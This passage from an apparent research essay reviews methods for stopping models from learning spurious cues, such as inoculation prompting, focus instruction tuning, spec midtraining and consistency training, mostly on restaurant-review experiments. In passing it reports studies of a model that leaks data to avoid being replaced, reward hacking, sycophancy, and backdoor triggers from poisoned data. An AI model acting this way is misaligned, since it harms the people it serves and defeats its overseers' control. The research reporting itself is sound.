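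The result of such a test depends on the model, as it did with SNLI. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options from an exam for Ukrainian judges and removed the questions it could often answer. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4 percent, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5 percent.

Ovcharov also controls for a model's bias toward one answer letter, which could otherwise be mistaken for the effect of a cue in the text. The test puts the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn, so a model that ignores the content averages exactly 25 percent, whichever letter it tends to choose.

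For the second stage, comparing options-only scores before and after training would show whether the model had become better at answering without the passage. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), reinforcement learning raised accuracy more on full questions than on the options alone. That is encouraging, but a gain in options-only accuracy could come from any cue in the options, not only from signs of which one a human wrote.

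Testing whether a model chooses an option because a person wrote it requires separate examples, in which GPT-5 wrote the correct option and a person wrote one of the wrong ones. The wrong option could be a real student's mistake in the same step of the solution. A model that chooses correct answers and a model that chooses human text would then pick different options. A control model trained on paraphrases would show how often the student's mistake is chosen for reasons other than its human authorship.

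The models would have to train until they scored well above chance, with enough room to write out their reasoning, and each dataset would need several runs. At the accuracies in Xin's experiment, detecting a 2-point difference between two gaps 80 percent of the time would take about 13,000 test questions if errors are independent, and GooseReason has more than that. A third model should train under the same conditions on questions with an obvious mark on every correct option. If it doesn't learn to follow the mark, the training is too short for a negative result about provenance to be informative.

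## Restaurant reviews and ways to tell a model which rule is meant

Someone would have to write new examples to separate human authorship from correctness in GooseReason. A developer without such examples can instead try to tell the model in words which rule is meant. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, and two groups used the same collection of restaurant reviews.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt contained a review and a list of the subjects it mentioned, such as food, service or ambience. They filtered the training data so that every review mentioning ambience was rated 3 or 4 and all others were rated 0, 1 or 2.

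The ambience tag doesn't determine the exact rating, so a rival rule has to use the text as well. One such rule is "choose between 3 and 4 if the review has the ambience tag and between 0, 1 and 2 if it doesn't, and let the wording decide within that range". It fits every label, as does the intended rule of rating the review by what it says about the restaurant. The test set reverses the correlation, so that reviews mentioning ambience have the lower ratings. Here are two invented test reviews:

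| Review | Ambience tag | Intended rule | Rival rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovely room, inedible food, never again | yes | 0 | 3 |
| The best noodles in the city | no | 4 | 2 |

If the reversal is complete, a model that follows the rival rule gets every test review wrong. Wichers and colleagues computed accuracy separately for each rating and averaged the results, so that a common rating wouldn't dominate the score.

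### Describing the cue during training

To fix this, they add a sentence to every training prompt saying that reviews in the ambience category have higher sentiment than others, and they leave it out of the test prompts. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) were testing the same idea at the time, and both teams' papers came out in October 2025 under the name *Inoculation Prompting*.

On the reversed reviews, the model trained with such a sentence did much better than both the model trained without it and the original Llama. The best of six versions recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Even the worst did substantially better than ordinary training followed by a test-prompt warning that ratings run from 0 to 4 regardless of category. That warning alone made only a small difference.

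Wichers and colleagues also tried control sentences that were almost identical but named food or shoe size instead of ambience. These worked much less well, so most of the gain comes from naming the right cue rather than from adding a sentence to the training prompt.

The wording also mattered. Describing the pattern worked better than instructing the model to give ambience reviews higher ratings, and calling ambience a category worked better than referring to reviews "about" ambience. Stating the two ranges of ratings worked slightly worse, although it describes the filter most exactly.

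In a second dataset the cue was food, and the prompts had no tags, so the model had to detect from the text that a review mentioned food. Inoculation still did significantly better than all the alternatives. This case is closer to ordinary data, where nobody tags the cue. But the two datasets also used different concepts as cues, so comparing them doesn't show how much the tags helped.

A developer may also suspect a cue that isn't in the data. When Wichers and colleagues used the same prompts on reviews without the correlation, accuracy did not fall significantly.

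### Why asking for a habit might prevent it

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on math answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary prompts in English, often in all capitals. When the training prompts asked for capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish but not in all capitals.

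Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. A model that is already likely to answer in Spanish needs little adjustment, so training does not change its general behavior much. The capitals are still surprising, so the model learns them. In a follow-up, they first taught a small model an invented association, such as that "Bob" speaks Spanish. A prompt that relied on the association prevented the habit only after the model had learned the association, which is good evidence that the prompt's effect depends on what it means to the model.

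Wichers and colleagues put a similar idea into a formula:

new level = old level + k × (level the labels reward − level the prompt already produces).

The old and new levels measure how strongly the model shows a habit under an ordinary prompt, before and after training. The factor k is the share of the learned change that carries over from the training prompt to an ordinary one. Suppose the model initially follows the ambience cue 10 percent of the time and the labels reward following it 100 percent of the time. A sentence about ambience raises the initial 10 percent to 80, while an irrelevant sentence leaves it at 10. The formula then gives these results under an ordinary prompt:

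| Sentence in the training prompts | Following the cue, k = 0.9 | Following the cue, k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| About ambience | 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28% | 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 18% |
| Irrelevant | 10 + 0.9 × 90 = 91% | 10 + 0.4 × 90 = 46% |

Wichers and colleagues tested writing styles such as playfulness and brevity, and found that k was usually close to 1. The formula also explains one of their failures. They wanted a model to learn empathy but not playfulness from responses that had both, so they asked for playful responses during training. The model learned neither, probably because asking for playfulness already makes responses more empathetic.

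According to the formula, the best prompt is the one that most strongly produces the unwanted habit before training. On the reviews, the correlation between the strength of this effect and accuracy after training was 0.90. But the comparison included irrelevant prompts, which did badly on both measures, so the figure may be of little help in choosing among prompts that all name the cue. In three other experiments, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69.

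One of those experiments used another ambiguous training dataset, in which users proposed answers to math problems and were always right. The rules "agree with the user" and "agree if the answer is correct" therefore fit the data equally well. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts made the model agree with wrong answers less often. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective, and no one would have expected this from the formula.

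### A fixed sentence is itself a cue

If the same sentence appears in every training prompt, the model can learn the rule "use the ambience tag when this sentence is present". The problem will then seem fixed in the test, where the sentence is absent. Tülu 3's false denials of inventions similarly depended on context, becoming less common when anything came before the question.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) develops this objection. If a fixed sentence acts as a cue for everything the model learns, an irrelevant sentence should suppress unwanted habits too, and even a relevant one should suppress the habits that developers want to keep. Rewording the sentence from one example to the next should weaken both effects. The researchers tested these predictions by repeating seven experiments from the two inoculation papers, though not the one with restaurant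 reviews. The table shows how strong they judged the evidence to be:

| Experiment | Irrelevant prompts suppress some traits | Inoculation also suppresses the wanted trait | Rewording restores the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | strong | strong | strong |
| Spanish and capitals | none | strong | strong |
| Bad medical advice | moderate | strong | strong |
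| Insecure code | moderate | strong | strong |
| Reward hacking | moderate | strong | strong |
| Toxic arguments | moderate | moderate | inconclusive |
| Hard-coded programs | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |

The "wanted" trait is sometimes only a stand-in. In the medical experiment, the "wanted" trait is giving bad medical advice, which the model is trained to do, and the unwanted trait is misbehaving on unrelated subjects.

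These results correspond to a k well below 1. In the right-hand column of the earlier table, where k is 0.4, even the irrelevant sentence cuts the use of the cue from 100 to 46 percent. But at the same k, a useful skill that training should have raised from 40 to 90 percent would reach only 60 percent under an ordinary prompt.

Rewording the sentence in thousands of ways restored most of the French and added only a little playfulness, but such clean results were rare. With insecure code and reward hacking, rewording removed most or all of the protection against broader misbehavior. The protection may have depended on the fixed sentence, or varied wording may make inoculation itself harder to learn. The researchers could not determine how much each factor contributed, and each of their data points comes from a single training run.

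They also identify another problem with some inoculation prompts. A request for code that passes only the given test fully describes what the training answers do. A model that follows it has almost nothing left to learn, so it picks up neither the unwanted habit nor anything else. This is less of a concern with the reviews, because a sentence about ambience doesn't reveal a particular review's rating.

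The researchers claim that some of the measured benefit of inoculation comes from the mismatch between training and test prompts. They still think the earlier results point in the right direction, and that when the method works well it mostly acts on the unwanted trait.

The review experiment holds up fairly well against this objection. The sentences about food and shoe size were just as fixed as the one about ambience, yet they helped much less. The inoculated model also did much better on the reversed reviews than the original Llama. If everything it learned had depended on the added sentence, removing that sentence should have brought its accuracy back to roughly the original Llama's.

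However, the model's use of the cue did become partly conditional on the prompt. When Wichers and colleagues put the sentence about ambience into the test prompt, the inoculated model was less accurate than the model trained without inoculation, which suggests that the inoculated model relied more on the tag. The trigger doesn't have to be the exact training sentence. Tan and colleagues found that models inoculated while learning to write insecure code could still misbehave broadly when the prompt included "You write insecure code", which was not a prompt used in training. Adding data can have a similar side effect. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with little effect alone can give a small model a hidden trigger once clean, contrasting examples are added.

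### Training a model to use or ignore a named feature

An inoculation prompt is useful only during training. In *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025) describe focus instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions about features so that, after training, a user can tell it which cues to use or ignore.

Their main experiment used natural language inference. They assigned each genre of text a label, then varied the instruction and the target answer together. Suppose a pair of sentences from a travel guide is an entailment, and the label assigned to travel writing is "contradiction". The targets are then:

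| Instruction | Target answer |
|---|---|
| None | entailment |
| Focus on the relationship between the sentences | entailment |
| Ignore the genre | entailment |
| Focus on the genre | contradiction |

The trained models followed these instructions with high accuracy, whether the genre agreed with its assigned label in 90 percent of the test examples or in 10 percent. When told to use the relationship or ignore the genre, they also scored above 80 percent on three genres that were not in the training data. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, unlike rewording inoculation prompts.

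In the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, the main comparison model was trained on the same target answers but without the instructions. The same pair of sentences could therefore have two different targets, and the input didn't indicate which applied. The model's lower scores show that the instructions carry necessary information, but not that focus tuning produces a better classifier than training on the correct labels alone.

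Lamb and colleagues also did not start from ambiguous data. In training, each genre went with its assigned label only a third of the time, as chance would predict with three labels, so most examples separated the two features. The filtered restaurant reviews contain no such examples. "Focus on the opinion" and "focus on ambience" would both call for a high rating whenever a review mentioned ambience, and a model could ignore the instruction without making a single mistake. (Naming a feature did help the classifiers trained on two coinciding features, but they had to rely on what the model already understood.)

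In a second experiment, Lamb and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers, such as whether a man or a woman asked the technical question at an engineering interview. After training on six kinds of social bias, models followed instructions about three kinds they had not been trained on roughly as well as instructions about the original six, though the user still has to know which bias to name.

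### Explaining the intended rule before fine-tuning

A developer may be able to explain the intended rule without knowing which other rules fit the data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) use a model spec, a document in which developers describe how a model should behave and why. Before fine-tuning, they train the model on many generated documents that discuss the spec.

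Li and colleagues demonstrate this with cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone could have these preferences because they value affordability, because they like American things, or just because they like those cheeses. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that attributed the preferences to affordability and another that attributed them to attachment to America. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

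The first model generalized to preferring affordable items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion, while the second generalized to more pro-American positions on political questions. Models trained on the documents and then given general instruction tuning without the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly, so the documents were not solely responsible.

The objection to inoculation doesn't apply here because both models were fine-tuned on identical data, so a special sentence in the training prompts can't explain the difference. The results above measure each value in its own subject areas. The evidence would be more direct if both models had to choose between a cheap import and an expensive American product, where the two values conflict.

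Li and colleagues also applied the method to a more serious problem. Their test puts a model in charge of a company's email, lets it discover that it may be replaced, and gives it a chance to prevent this by doing harm, for example by leaking data. The fine-tuning conversations were short and contained nothing like this situation. The table shows how often two models misbehaved, in percent:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
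|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68 | 54 |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5 | 7 |

With enough fine-tuning data that included written reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero even without the documents, so the documents seem most useful when demonstrations are scarce.

The spec's content also matters. Models that had learned only a list of rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5, explaining the reasons for the rules reduced the rate of this from 20 to 2 percent, while adding more detailed rules of the same total length reduced it to 12 percent. A longer list of rules still leaves their purpose unclear, and the cheese preferences are ambiguous in the same way.

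### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training rewards a model for giving similar answers across different samples or versions of a prompt, and it requires no description of either rule. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods on models they had first trained on restaurant reviews with the same ambience correlation. After that first stage, the models followed the cue on 40 percent of the reversed reviews on average.

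Consistency training then reduced this figure in 86 of 173 runs, about half. Its effect on other habits was more consistent. It reduced reward hacking in 63 percent of runs, but it tended to make flattery worse, reducing agreement with users' wrong answers in only 25 percent.

Five of the methods train the model on new answers that it writes itself. One of them samples three answers and keeps the one in which the model is most confident. This wouldn't stop the model from using the ambience cue, because a model that rates every ambience review highly already gives consistent answers, and those answers contain no information about which rule the developers meant. Using a separate reward model to choose the answers did not help either, as only 8 of 20 runs reduced the use of the cue.

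The other two methods train the model to treat a prompt the same way with and without a biasing cue. Activation consistency training (ACT), which compares the model's internal activations on the two versions, reduced use of the cue in 6 of 20 runs. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which compares its outputs, reduced it in 14 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from an even split. Models trained with BCT also averaged only 26 percent on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test on which guessing gets 25 percent, so some may have stopped following the cue because they had lost most of their general ability.

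In an exploratory test with two 70-billion-parameter models, 9 of 10 runs reduced the use of the cue, and the average reduction over all ten was 25.5 points. Larger models may respond differently. But the test used only one random seed, so the ten runs apparently started from just two biased models and are much weaker evidence than ten independent runs would be.

### What the developer has to know

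The methods differ most in how much they require a developer to know about the cue:

| Method | Knowledge of the cue | What else the developer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | enough to describe it | a sentence for the training prompts |
| Focus instruction tuning | its value in each training example and the label it suggests | examples in which that label is wrong |
| Model spec midtraining | none | documents explaining the intended rule |
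| Consistency training on the model's own answers | none | more prompts |
| ACT and BCT | enough to write prompts with and without it | pairs of such prompts |

A rough description is sometimes enough for inoculation. Tan and colleagues trained a model on data in which a secret string of characters triggered bad behavior. A training prompt that mentioned only "an unusual token" greatly weakened the trigger, even though it didn't identify the string or the affected examples. But every inoculation prompt that Wichers and colleagues list for the reviews names a category, and naming the wrong one did little good. It would be useful to know whether a prompt with only the words "one of the categories is misleading" would work.

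A developer who has noticed the ambience correlation can also look for negative reviews that mention ambience. Even a modest number would show the model that the tag doesn't determine the rating. An inoculated model, by contrast, may go back to using the tag when a prompt mentions it. Inoculation makes more sense when such reviews are unavailable or too expensive to label.

If nobody has noticed the correlation, the only usable methods are those that don't require naming it. Tie training is one, but it needs pairs of answers known to be equally good. Consistency training had no reliable effect on the reviews. Explaining the intended rule in advance has produced better results, but those results concern values and conduct. "Rate the review by what the writer thought of the restaurant" is an easy rule to explain, and Llama could presumably follow it before being trained on the filtered reviews,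 but it still learned to use the ambience tag.
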